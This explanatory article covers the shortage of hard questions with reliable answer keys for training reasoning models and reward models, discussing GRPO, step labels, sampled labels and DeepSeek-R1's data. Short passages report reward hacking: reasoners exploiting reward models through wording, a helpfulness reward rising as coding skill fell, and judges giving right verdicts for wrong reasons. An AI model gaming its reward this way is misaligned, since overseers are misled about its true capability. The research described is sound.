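# The shortage of hard questions and reliable answers for training AI reasoning models and reward models

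## Why reasoning models need hard questions and known answers

A reasoning model, or *reasoner*, is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) made such models well known. A reasoner gets much of its skill from practice during training. It attempts questions in mathematics, programming and other fields, a program marks the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This practice requires questions that the model still gets wrong and a reliable way to tell whether an attempt is right.

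*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) listed the shortage of "more challenging questions and the corresponding outcome labels" among the field's open challenges. It claimed that the shortage holds back reasoning models throughout their training, and also holds back *reward models*, the separate models that score a reasoning model's work. By April 2025, when the survey was written, developers were already training on each year's competition problems, and the survey described the supply of questions with expert human answers as close to its limit.

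### One round of training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on a pool of questions, each stored with an *answer key*, which is a reference answer for a maths problem or a set of tests for a programming task. In each round, the training program draws a batch of questions and has the model attempt each one several times, often eight or sixteen. The model generates text partly at random, so the attempts differ. A complete attempt, including both the reasoning and the final answer, is called a *rollout*.

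Next, a *verifier* compares each rollout with the reference answer. In maths, it may only check whether the rollout's final answer matches. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The term *outcome label* can mean either this score for the final result or the reference answer used to assign it.

The rewards then have to become changes in the model. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each rollout with the others on the same question:

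advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well the reasoner should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead. It adjusts every word of a rollout equally, so, as *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out, the adjustment doesn't show which step made the answer right or wrong. After the update, the program draws another batch.

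Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and one succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success gets an advantage of 0.875 ÷ 0.33, or about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.125 ÷ 0.33, or about −0.38. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives a shortcut to the same numbers. A success gets the square root of (failures ÷ successes), and a failure gets minus the square root of (successes ÷ failures). Some versions of the algorithm divide by the sample standard deviation, which makes the advantages +2.475 and −0.354.

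Now suppose all eight attempts fail. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0. Comparing the eight long solutions therefore doesn't change the model. The same is true if all eight succeed, because every reward then equals the mean of 1.

### Too easy and too hard

The model's *pass rate* on a question, p, is the share of its rollouts that are correct. With G independent rollouts, all succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group, the only kind that gives a signal, is what remains:

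1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group, 8 rollouts | Chance of a mixed group, 64 rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% |

An *effective question* is one that the current model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly. A *hard question* is one that the model rarely answers correctly, and the table shows the extra computing it requires. At a pass rate of 2%, eight rollouts give a signal about one time in seven. Sixty-four rollouts give a signal nearly three times in four, but they take eight times as much computing. At a pass rate of zero, no number of rollouts helps, because there is no successful reasoning to reinforce (*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2026).

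Many questions in real pools are too hard or too easy for the model being trained. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, ran Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, eight times on each of 37,970 competition-style maths problems. It failed every time on 34.3% of them and succeeded every time on 17.1%, so about half the pool gave no signal. Increasing the number of rollouts per question from 4 to 32 only halved the share of groups that gave no signal during training, from 62% to 31%, because most of those groups came from questions with pass rates very close to 0 or 1.

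*MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of count for a much larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 78,000 maths problems from widely used training sets. Only 12.2% of the problems were effective. The model never solved 6.3% and solved the remaining 81% or so every time. As one would expect, its wasted questions were overwhelmingly too easy, whereas the small model's were mostly too hard, although the two question pools differ, so this isn't a clean comparison. Training on the whole collection raised the large model's average on eight maths benchmarks by 1.1 points, while training on the best filtered subset raised it by 5.8.

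So how hard a question is depends on the model and the conditions under which it answers. When Lu and colleagues swapped one model for another on a fixed set of problems, 32.3% moved between the never-solved, sometimes-solved and always-solved groups. Raising the limit on answer length from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) also cut the share of never-solved problems from 33.1% to 10.6%, which means that many problems seemed hard because the model had not had room to finish them.

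A fixed question set also becomes less useful as training goes on. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, reports that the model answers a growing number of questions correctly every time, so each batch holds fewer questions that provide a training signal. To compensate, the system generates rollouts for extra questions, discards the groups in which every rollout gets the same mark, and continues until the batch is full. This keeps the signal steady, but in Koyluoglu's tests the procedure generated 137 rollouts for every 64 that it used. It also can only pick from the questions already in the pool.

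### Why middling questions are not enough

There is some case for simply training on questions with pass rates near 50%. Koyluoglu proves that the total size of the advantages in a group is proportional to the spread of its rewards, which is greatest when half the rollouts succeed. By the formula above, the advantages in a group with four successes in eight add up to 8 in absolute size, against about 5.3 for a group with one success. Questions with pass rates near 50% are also the most likely to give a mixed group.

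But training on questions of medium difficulty brings limited gains. Koyluoglu's method steers training towards such questions, and on 500 held-out problems it mainly made the model more consistent. The share of problems solved in all 16 attempts rose from 12.8% before training to 15.1%, compared with 14.2% under ordinary random selection. The share solved at least once in 16 attempts ended at 75.0%, no better than the 75.5% from random selection. These were short runs on a small model, so they don't settle what longer training could do. They are consistent, though, with a problem described in *Reinforce-Ada* (2025). When every question gets the same number of rollouts and groups whose marks all agree are thrown away, hard questions tend to drop out and training drifts towards a narrow middle band of difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes spending more rollouts on hard questions, which recovers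 some of the signal.

People who build training tasks aim for pass rates below 50%. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain drew on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build such tasks. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One described a useful mixture as some tasks at 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%, with the 0% tasks becoming learnable after some training. Once a task reached about 70%, a developer might discard it for harder ones.

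The lower limit of 2–3% makes sense for a laboratory that can run large groups of rollouts, but much less for one that can't. Luo and colleagues derive the pass rate at which the risk of a group giving no signal falls to a chosen level. For a 50% chance of a signal, their formula gives a pass rate of about 8% with 8 rollouts and about 1% with 64. The upper limit can't be justified the same way, because at a 70% pass rate nearly every group still contains both right and wrong answers. It looks more like a judgement about where more computing would help most.

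### Why neither questions nor labels suffice alone

If a hard question has no answer key, the verifier has nothing to compare the model's rollouts with, so it can't give a reward even if one rollout in a thousand is excellent.

Known answers are also of little use when the questions are too easy. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model attempt each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, 128 times. The model succeeded between 121 and 127 times on 2,147 of the questions. Ordinary RLVR on those questions moved its average over five maths benchmarks from 40.6% to 40.7%. Training on the same number of questions from a harder collection, with pass rates near 50%, raised it to 44.0%. Both sets had known answers, but only the second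 gave the model much of a mix of right and wrong attempts to learn from. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a task supports no learning unless something can evaluate the outcome, and that a reward that scales to any number of attempts has limited value if the model keeps meeting familiar situations.

The hardest questions most need reliable answers, but a model's own results help least in checking those answers. When a model fails every attempt, the question may be too hard, it may be impossible, or its stored answer may be wrong. The model scores zero in all three cases. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a 0% success rate is therefore suspect unless a second person has solved it without seeing the answer.

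### The same two needs in reward models

An answer key works only for questions that someone has already answered. A reward model is meant to score attempts without an answer key. Developers train it on marked attempts, and it then estimates whether a new attempt is right. During a reasoning model's training, it can supply the reward in place of an answer key or alongside one. The results are mixed. Ke and colleagues cite experiments in which adding a reward model to training made little difference, and others in which it helped a great deal. After training, the reward model can choose among answers, as when the reasoning model writes 50 solutions to a new problem and the system returns the one with the highest score. This is a form of *inference-time scaling*, which means spending more computing on each question instead of on further training.

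The simplest kind learns from outcome labels. It reads a question and a complete attempt and gives a score r, which a standard function σ turns into a probability between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a right attempt and c = 0 for a wrong one, training adjusts the model to make

c log σ(r) + (1 − c) log(1 − σ(r))

as large as possible, which pushes σ(r) towards 1 on right attempts and towards 0 on wrong ones. A second recipe trains on pairs, each with one right and one wrong attempt, and widens the gap between their scores. If both attempts must answer the same question, only an effective question can supply a pair. One success in eight rollouts yields seven pairs, four successes yield sixteen, and eight failures yield none. A reward model thus depends on the same supply as the reasoner, in the form of right and wrong attempts at hard questions, correctly marked.

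Outcome labels can mislead the training of both kinds of model, because a rollout can reach the right answer by bad reasoning or by luck. Wang and colleagues sorted about 7,400 MATH training problems by the form of their answers and found that 56% had answers from a fairly small set of candidates. Nearly a quarter had a whole number between −10 and 10, and a random guess from that range would be right about once in 21 tries. GRPO gives a lucky guess the same advantage as a sound derivation, and the advantage is largest where successes are rarest. A lone success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of +3.87.

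One fix is to use *step labels*, which mark each step of a solution as right or wrong, so that a reward model trained on them can score the reasoning as well as the result. Step labels require far more marking, and Ke and colleagues add that their meaning is often unclear in long solutions where the model is supposed to reconsider and correct itself. If step 12 is wrong and step 15 corrects it, a marker could reasonably pass or fail either step 12 or the detour as a whole.

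That expense leads Ke and colleagues to ask, in the same survey, whether the annotation budget for reward models would bring steadier and more general improvement if developers spent it directly on the reasoner, which learns in a closely related way. The conflict is mild for outcome labels, because marking a reasoner's rollouts against an answer key also produces many marked attempts, and a developer can train a reward model on them without paying for more marking. Step labels compete more directly for the budget, because a person who spends an afternoon checking the steps of old solutions can't use that time to write or answer new questions.

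## Labels for reward models, from PRM800K to automatic step marking

The first large collections of labels for reward models involved almost no marking by people. In 2021 Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built GSM8K, about 8,500 school maths word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), they had a language model write 100 solutions to each of the roughly 7,500 training problems. A program labelled each solution by its final answer alone, which turned 7,500 known answers into about 750,000 outcome labels. The team then trained a reward model to predict these labels.

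Using the reward model to choose among 100 solutions to each new problem helped about as much as making the first model 30 times larger. But accuracy rose only up to about 400 solutions per problem, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a very large pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the reward model scores highly. They also suspected that the reward model relied more on coarse cues than on careful checking, because a small one did well at judging a large model's solutions.

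### People mark the steps

A year later, a DeepMind team tested whether marking the steps would work better. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a GSM8K problem, its reference solution and a model's attempt, and asked them to find the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. The team counted every step before the mistake as right and every step from there on as wrong, so annotators could label a whole attempt with one judgement. The team removed about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 attempts.

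The step labels made little difference to the final answers. When a reward model chose among 96 attempts, the final answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with outcome labels and 14.1% with step labels. Among solutions with the right answer, 4.4% contained a wrong step with outcome labels and 3.5% with step labels, a gap much smaller than the disagreement between raters. Reward models trained on outcome labels gave scores that agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels themselves. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. On short arithmetic problems, correct steps are presumably the best available clue to a right answer.

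The picture changed on harder problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let’s Verify Step by Step*, worked at OpenAI with models built on GPT-4 and with the competition problems of MATH. Their human markers labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unpromising. Marking stopped at the first wrong step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly 11 labels per solution. (PRM stands for *process reward model*, the field's name for a reward model that scores steps.)

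Because the markers' time was expensive, the team used its current best reward model to pick solutions that scored highly but ended in a wrong answer. The reward model had to be wrong about at least one step in each, so the human marks were sure to correct something. The team retrained the reward model several times along the way and used it to rank new solutions. In a later simulation, with a large reward model in place of the human markers, each label selected this way was worth about 2.6 randomly chosen ones. The method requires an answer key to identify which high-scoring solutions are wrong.

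To test the result, the team had its model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The reward model trained on step labels picked a right answer for 78.2% of the problems, the one trained on outcome labels for 72.4%, and a simple majority vote for 69.6%. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, and the outcome-label set was about ten times larger, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the label type. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with small models trained on identical solutions, using the large reward model to mark them, and step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Outcome labels also worked better when they came from the large reward model than from answer matching. The large model could reject a solution that reached the right answer by bad reasoning, so part of the advantage of step labels probably comes from removing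 those false positives.

PRM800K became the standard set of human step labels, but about 20% of its labels are wrong, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies. The review takes this figure from *DeepSeekMath*.

Even with highly qualified markers, human step labels get less reliable, as well as more expensive, as the questions get harder. For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team recruited people with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first error in solutions written by language models. The experts hesitated so much over competition problems that the team gave them the reference solutions. Three experts marked each solution, and the team added up to two more if they disagreed. It discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five experts agreed. Even among the flawed solutions it kept, the first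 three experts had agreed on the location of the error only 59.4% of the time for MATH problems and 47.8% for Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level set.

### Sampling in place of people

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human marker with sampling. To label a step, a language model continues the solution from that step several times, usually eight, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

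hard estimate = 1 if any continuation reaches the known answer, otherwise 0

soft estimate = continuations that reach the known answer ÷ all continuations

If three of eight continuations succeed, the hard estimate is 1 and the soft estimate is 0.375. The method labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems without any human marking. When the team labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand, the hard estimate agreed with 86% of those labels. Reinforcement learning with the resulting reward model raised Mistral-7B's score on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when using a reward model trained on outcome labels.

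But 160 steps of school arithmetic are little evidence about labels on hard questions, where the method has a basic problem. Suppose a model makes a correct step in a very hard problem, and only 1% of continuations from there reach the right answer. The chance that all eight continuations fail is 0.99^8, or about 92%. So the hard estimate will usually mark the step as wrong, even though a reasoner most needs to learn steps like this. The soft estimate is also 0 when all eight fail.

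More continuations would reduce the chance of a miss, but getting it down to 5% takes 299 of them. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports that running eight continuations for each of about a million steps took roughly 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors. If computing time grew in proportion, 299 continuations per step would take about 860,000 hours.

More continuations would also make the opposite error, marking a flawed step right, more common. Suppose another step is flawed, but 10% of continuations still reach the right answer, either because the model corrects the mistake or by luck. With eight continuations, the hard estimate marks this step right 57% of the time. With 64, it does so almost every time. In a check by Wang, Li and colleagues, the accuracy of the hard estimate peaked at four continuations and then declined, and they suspected false positives. According to *Beyond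 the First Error*, the problem is worse with reasoning models because they often go back and correct themselves.

Even with unlimited samples, the soft estimate would still label the correct step in the example 0.01 and the flawed one 0.10. The estimate measures how likely a particular model is to solve the problem from a given point, and on hard problems that can have little to do with whether the step is right.

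Sampling also still needs an answer key, although it can turn one known answer into many step labels. It works best on questions that the model writing the continuations was trained on. When Math-Shepherd removed the questions behind its 160 test steps from that model's training data, the labels became markedly worse.

### Which labels find errors

The Qwen team found these weaknesses while building its own reward models. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on step labels from people, from sampling, and from a larger language model that judged each step directly. They tested the resulting reward models on ProcessBench, where a model must identify the first wrong step or mark the whole solution correct. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy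 on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that marks every solution correct gets 0.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Sampling (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
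| Larger model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The reward model trained on the Qwen team's sampled labels did best on school problems but fell far behind on Olympiad problems. It passed only 41.3% of the fully correct OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 87.3% for the model trained on PRM800K. One would expect this if sampling had marked many correct but difficult steps as wrong. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data had the opposite problem. It passed 93.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions but located the error in only 7.4% of the flawed ones.

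PRM800K did best with the fewest samples, even though about a fifth of its labels may be wrong and its markers saw only MATH problems. One plausible explanation is that human mistakes are fairly scattered, whereas sampling makes consistent errors on the hardest steps.

The same reward models ranked differently when Zhang and colleagues had them choose the best of eight solutions, the kind of test earlier teams had relied on. The model trained on the Qwen team's sampled labels averaged 65.9%, the one trained on the judging model's labels 65.3% and the one trained on PRM800K 64.9%, all below the 66.2% from a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues blame the test, which checks only the final answer. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems contain a wrong step, and the share rises to 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A reward model gets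 no credit for rejecting such a solution. This also weakens Math-Shepherd's evidence that its labels were better than PRM800K's, because that evidence also came from choosing among solutions.

Cleaning the sampled labels helps. The Qwen team kept only the solutions for which sampling and the judging model agreed on where the first error was. A reward model trained on these solutions, roughly 40% of the data, found errors about as well as one trained on all the judging model's labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) corrected sampled labels instead of discarding them, which raised a 7-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench average from 30.4 to 44.3, still well below the 56.5 from human labels.

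### Step rewards from outcome labels

Another approach does without step labels altogether. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a reward model on outcome labels, but defines its score for a solution y as

r = β log (π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the reward model, which is itself a language model, would write y, and π_ref(y) is the same probability under a fixed reference model. The scaling constant β is 0.05 in the experiments. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so the score divides exactly into a contribution from each word, and therefore from each step. If training on right and wrong solutions has made a step three times as probable, that step's reward is 0.05 × log 3, or about 0.055.

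PRIME, a 2025 training method, brings this idea into reinforcement learning. As the reasoner practises, PRIME keeps updating the reward model on the latest rollouts, using only their outcome labels. The updates matter because a fixed step-scoring reward model loses accuracy as training proceeds, as Gupta and Joshi report from PRIME's results. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that as the reasoner changes, its text becomes less like the reward model's training examples, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Math-Shepherd had the same problem earlier. Before reinforcement learning, its reward model chose correct answers to 37.3% of MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After training had improved the reasoner, the reward model scored 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%.

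PRIME doesn't need step labels, but it still needs an answer key for every question, and it still gives credit to the steps that led to a lucky right answer. Step labels also seem to work better for locating errors. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the best ProcessBench result came from a Qwen reward model with large-scale step supervision, while a model trained on machine-made pseudo-labels scored very low.

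Newer methods get step labels from other sources. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic checking to build solutions with a deliberate error, so the position of the first mistake is already known. Proof checkers such as Lean can similarly mark steps in formal proofs. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) uses a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through a few of its many sub-networks, and labels each step by how confidently the model chooses those sub-networks. These labels take little computation and need no answer key, but nothing outside the model confirms that a confident step is correct.

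A reward model's mistakes matter more when it supplies the training reward, because the reasoner can learn to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a reasoner trained against a step-scoring reward model lost 43% of its gain in reward when its responses were rephrased, which suggests that much of the gain had come from wording rather than logic. DeepSeek-R1's developers avoided learned reward models in its reasoning training partly because of the risk of such exploitation.

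### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so researchers can check whether the reasons are good. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a dataset in which experts had compared pairs of responses and explained their preferences. GPT-5 broke each explanation into separate points. The team then asked 19 language models to choose between the same responses and give their reasons, and another model matched those reasons with the experts' points. Each reason could match only one point, so a single vague remark couldn't cover several. A model's *rationale consistency* is the average share of the experts' points that it recovers.

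In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The experts preferred the second response, and so did two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, so both models would be scored as correct if the label recorded only the preferred response. The experts had noted that the first response left out the game's name and broke the length limit. The larger model, o3, found both faults and recovered three of the experts' four points. o3-mini recovered none. It favored the second response for its emoji and its heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but it didn't check their length.

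Across the whole test, o3-mini chose the experts' preferred response about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. Some of that shortfall may be harmless, since a model can have a good reason that the experts didn't mention. The paper calls the pattern "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its aims, but reliance on shortcuts would explain these results just as well.

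Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency. The team therefore multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for the reasons, so that a correct verdict with no matching reason earned nothing. This raised rationale consistency from 25% to 37%, and the resulting reward model beat a verdict-only version by 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench, two benchmarks of judging ability. The extra signal came from explanations that people had written, so the improvement depended on a more detailed and more expensive kind of human label.

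## DeepSeek-R1 and training on answers that can be checked

The Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading reasoning model without step labels. *DeepSeek-R1* was released with the model in January 2025 and later gained long data appendices. The paper begins with an experiment called R1-Zero, in which the developers applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model trained only to predict text. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions because they suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried.

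Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each. Fixed rules gave a rollout credit for a correct final answer or a working program, and further credit for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections, but they did not score the reasoning itself. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US competition exam for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

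R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions, then ran reinforcement learning with similar rules and a bonus for keeping to one language. The resulting model wrote several solutions to each of a large set of questions. DeepSeek kept the correct ones, added general material such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned on all of it, about 800,000 examples. In a last round of reinforcement learning, rules checked the answers to some questions, while learned reward models scored responses to general requests for helpfulness and safety. R1 reached 79.8% on the AIME, hardly better than R1-Zero, but its rating on the programming-contest site Codeforces was 2,029, compared with 1,444 for R1-Zero.

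### The questions behind R1

The appendices give separate counts for reinforcement learning and for supervised fine-tuning.

| Subject | Questions for reinforcement learning | Examples for supervised fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | 26,000 | 395,285 |
| Code | 17,000 | 211,129 |
| Science | 22,000 | 10,124 |
| Logic | 15,000 | 10,395 |
| General requests | 66,000 | 177,812 |

The supervised column counts finished solutions, while the reinforcement learning column counts questions. One question can supply several solutions, so the 395,285 maths examples may come from fewer questions. The reinforcement learning counts are also a little uncertain. The appendix text lists 8,000 bug-fixing tasks in addition to the 17,000 code questions. It also gives R1-Zero's 10,400 steps as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 questions, far more than the table lists.

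The answer to every maths question is a number, an expression or an equation. DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check. The science questions are all multiple choice with four to eight options, so a blind guess is right 12.5% to 25% of the time, which makes the science set less useful than its size suggests.

Coding problems took more work because contest sites don't publish their hidden tests. For 7,655 problems from Codeforces and a similar site, AtCoder, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then discarded tests that correct submissions failed and, from the rest, selected tests that incorrect submissions failed. This method depended on past submissions that had already been judged.

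### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards

The developers avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks mainly because of the risk of *reward hacking*, the exploitation mentioned earlier, which they had seen in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to counter it would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

The paper's example of this problem is its helpfulness reward model. As training against that model continued, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. The example is indirect evidence about reward models for reasoning, since a model that scores helpfulness may be easier to exploit than one that scores mathematics.

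In a section on failed attempts, DeepSeek listed three problems with step-scoring reward models: reward hacking and the familiar difficulties of defining a step and marking steps well at scale. It acknowledged that these models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but said their benefit during large-scale reinforcement learning didn't justify the extra computing. The section gives no measurements, and DeepSeek warned readers not to conclude that the approach can't work.

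DeepSeek used a model as a verifier when it collected supervised examples, but that model compared each solution with a known answer, so all of the project's reasoning training relied on answer keys. Providing one short answer per question takes far less human labeling than PRM800K's 800,000 step labels, but this method excludes any question without a short answer, however instructive it might be.

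The paper concludes that the resources that matter are "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources", rather than large-scale human annotation. The computing was fairly cheap by the standards of large models. Training R1-Zero and R1 from the existing base model took about 147,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, which DeepSeek priced at $294,000.

### The open collections

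Other researchers wanted questions of the same kind, and many were already available in NuminaMath, which Project Numina had published with more than 860,000 problems and worked solutions. A later version passed 900,000. But a worked solution still has to be turned into an answer that can be checked. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) searched NuminaMath and a few smaller sets for questions that suit reinforcement learning. *DAPO* gathered its own, much smaller set, DAPO-Math-17K. According to *AIPO* (2026), the questions in that set came from competition homepages and the Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition maths. *DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) drew mainly on informal discussions on the forum Math StackExchange.

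| Collection | Questions | Main sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NuminaMath | over 860,000 | Chinese school exams, olympiads, US competitions, machine-written problems |
| Big-Math | 251,122 | NuminaMath, with MATH and two smaller competition sets |
| DAPO-Math-17K | about 17,000 | Art of Problem Solving, competition homepages |
| DeepMath-103K | about 103,000 | Math StackExchange, with some of NuminaMath |

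Filtering removes most of the raw problems. Albalak and colleagues began with 643,374 and kept 204,112. Their filters matched 117,018 multiple-choice questions, 87,984 questions with several parts, 40,509 proofs and 27,952 near-duplicates, and some problems matched more than one filter. They also dropped NuminaMath problems whose solutions didn't contain exactly one clearly marked final answer. Of the 150,563 olympiad problems, only 33,485 remained, and about 30,000 of the original set had matched the proof filter.

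Some of the lost questions can be recovered. Albalak and colleagues had a large language model rewrite multiple-choice questions without the options, which returned 47,010 to the collection. *DAPO* rewrote questions to avoid errors in reading formulas. If the answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model changed the question to ask for a + b + c, so that every stored answer was a whole number. An answer of (3 + √5)/2 becomes 10, which is easy to check. But a rollout that arrives at the wrong answer (5 + √3)/2 also gives 10 and gets full credit.

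Filters for difficulty have more effect on what a reasoner can learn. For most of its sources, Big-Math dropped a question if a small Llama model failed to produce the stored answer in any of 64 attempts and a much larger one failed in all of its five to eight. This was meant to remove questions with wrong stored answers, but Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that it very likely removed the hardest valid questions too. They also removed rewritten questions that the small model always solved. *ReDiPPO* (2026) discarded training questions that the model solved in all eight attempts but kept those it never solved. It also used only the 40,188 DeepMath questions with whole-number answers, well under half the collection.

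The construction of DeepMath-103K, a dataset meant to be hard, shows how difficult it is to collect hard questions with reliable answers. He et al. started with about 2.87 million raw questions. They removed overlaps with standard benchmarks, then had GPT-4o rate each remaining question six times and kept those with an average difficulty of at least 5 on a competition scale. GPT-4o also rewrote conversational posts as questions with a single answer. Finally, they had DeepSeek-R1 answer each question three times and kept only the questions for which all three answers matched one another and the original source's answer, where there was one. This left about 95,000 questions, or 3.3% of the original set, and the team added 8,000 easier ones.

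That last test favours questions R1 already solves reliably. If R1 gets a question right half the time, all three solutions will be right only one time in eight. If it gets the question right 20% of the time, that falls to 0.8%. Three matching wrong answers would also pass if the source gave no answer to contradict them. The questions that passed were still useful for the models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that He and colleagues trained, but they offer much less to a model as strong as R1. The procedure cost $138,000 in GPT-4o fees and took 127,000 hours on H20 graphics processors. Training R1-Zero and R1 together took not many more processor hours, though on a different chip.

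### The same competitions again

Adding up the sizes of the open collections overstates the supply because they share many problems. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) examined sixteen of them, including Big-Math, DAPO-Math-17K and DeepMath-103K. After removing repeats within each collection, it counted 1,673,514 entries but only 1,197,691 different problem texts. So about 28% of the entries are repeats across collections, and counting reworded copies would raise that share.

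The questions also come mostly from a few sources. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) traces questions to where they first appeared. Its largest non-synthetic groups are about 342,000 questions from Chinese school exams, 297,000 from olympiads and 107,000 from the Art of Problem Solving forum. Math StackExchange supplies about 97,000. He et al. compared DeepMath-103K with several other collections and found that about 82,800 of its questions appeared in none of the others. Forums can therefore add new questions, but turning posts into usable questions made DeepMath so expensive.

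Reusing competition problems also makes progress harder to measure. In the raw pool for DeepMath, He and colleagues found matches for 90% of the problems in the 2024 AIME and 76.6% of those in a standard 500-problem MATH test. The first figure probably exaggerates the overlap. One of the published matches pairs a question about all routes across a 20×20 grid with an AIME question about paths that change direction exactly four times, and solving one wouldn't reveal the answer to the other.

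Researchers still train on these sets. *DLaR* (November 2026) uses DAPO-Math-17K for all its models, more than a year and a half after the set appeared. Sharing a fixed set makes experiments easier to compare, but the set gives less signal as models improve.

### Does the training add anything new?

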